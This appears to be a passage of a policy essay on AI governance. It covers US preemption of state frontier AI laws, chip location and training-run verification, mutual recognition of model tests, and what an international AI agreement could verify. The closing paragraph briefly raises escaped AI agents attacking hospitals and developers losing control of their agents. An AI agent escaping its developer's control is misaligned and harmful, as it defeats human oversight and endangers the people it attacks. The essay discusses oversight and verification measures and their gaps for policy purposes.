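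For three years, the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws about their use. According to its sponsors, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would have become federal standards that state attorneys general could still enforce. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill would turn minimum standards into maximum ones, because states could no longer add protections when new dangers appeared.

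Companies reasonably object to having to follow 50 different sets of rules for one model, but with three similar laws in force or on the way, that problem is still small. Overriding state laws would be easier to justify if the federal law were at least as strict and someone were ready to enforce it. So far, Congress has passed nothing to replace the state laws.

A narrow override might not affect California's suit against OpenAI. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to every business and so don't "specifically" regulate AI development. OpenAI could argue that an order about how it tests models would have the same effect as an AI law, and judges might disagree about that for years.

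### Controlling chips and cloud computing

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, and a few companies design and make nearly all of them. Governments can therefore track chips much more easily than models, which are software and easy to copy. Export controls can keep chips from a country's developers, and a cloud company can cut off a customer that ignores an order to stop.

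A chip can also help prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies in two thousandths must be within 300 kilometres of the server. This could reveal that a chip sold to Singapore had moved to another continent, provided that nobody could copy the chip's secret key.

A chip's location doesn't show what it is being used for. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and have the developer account for the records. If a company secretly used 1% of its chips for a forbidden training run, inspecting 300 chips would give a 95% chance of finding at least one used for that run. Inspectors could then rerun a short stretch of the training to check the developer's account.

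The method is unproven at this scale and would miss undeclared chips. It would also be less useful against small distilled models such as Heron Mini. Chip controls are therefore better for verifying a limit on the largest training runs than for preventing the spread of dangerous abilities.

### Recognising another country's tests

Mutual recognition would let a developer test a model once and use the result in several countries. Each government could verify that an approved laboratory had followed an agreed method. It could also compare digital fingerprints to check that the model on sale was the one the laboratory had tested. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a model's parameters, and it changes if anyone alters them.

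A model's behaviour depends on its instructions and surrounding software as well as its parameters, as OpenAI found when it repeated July's tests with ChatGPT's protections. Matching parameters are therefore not enough, and the fingerprint would also have to cover such protections, or the receiving country would need to test them itself.

When regulators accept one another's test results, one regulator's mistake can spread to the others. European authorities had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX, and after the two crashes they reviewed the plane themselves before letting it fly again. AI regulators could guard against this by repeating a random selection of one another's tests. Without such checks, developers would have a reason to choose the most lenient laboratory.

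### What an international agreement could verify

The European Union renewed its push for a global AI pact after November's American elections, according to Uuk. Henna Virkkunen, its technology commissioner, is pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Civil society groups and several researchers have urged EU leaders to support it, and to build their own capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results.

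Arms control shows how much verification matters. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to destroy a class of missiles, and American inspectors then spent 13 years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a very large weapons programme after signing it.

An AI agreement would fall somewhere between the two. Inspectors could count chips in declared data centres, measure their electricity use and check a sample of training runs. Satellites could help find large undeclared sites. These methods would not reliably reveal a small training run, a better algorithm or a stolen copy of a model. A promise not to use AI for cyberattacks would be even harder to verify, because attackers and defenders can use the same model to find flaws.

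Countries would also worry that inspectors might steal their developers' methods, so they could start with commitments that reveal less, such as reporting escaped agents to one another and keeping an emergency line open. These commitments would not verify that anyone was showing restraint, but a country whose hospitals were under attack could ask whether another country's developer had lost control of its agents.
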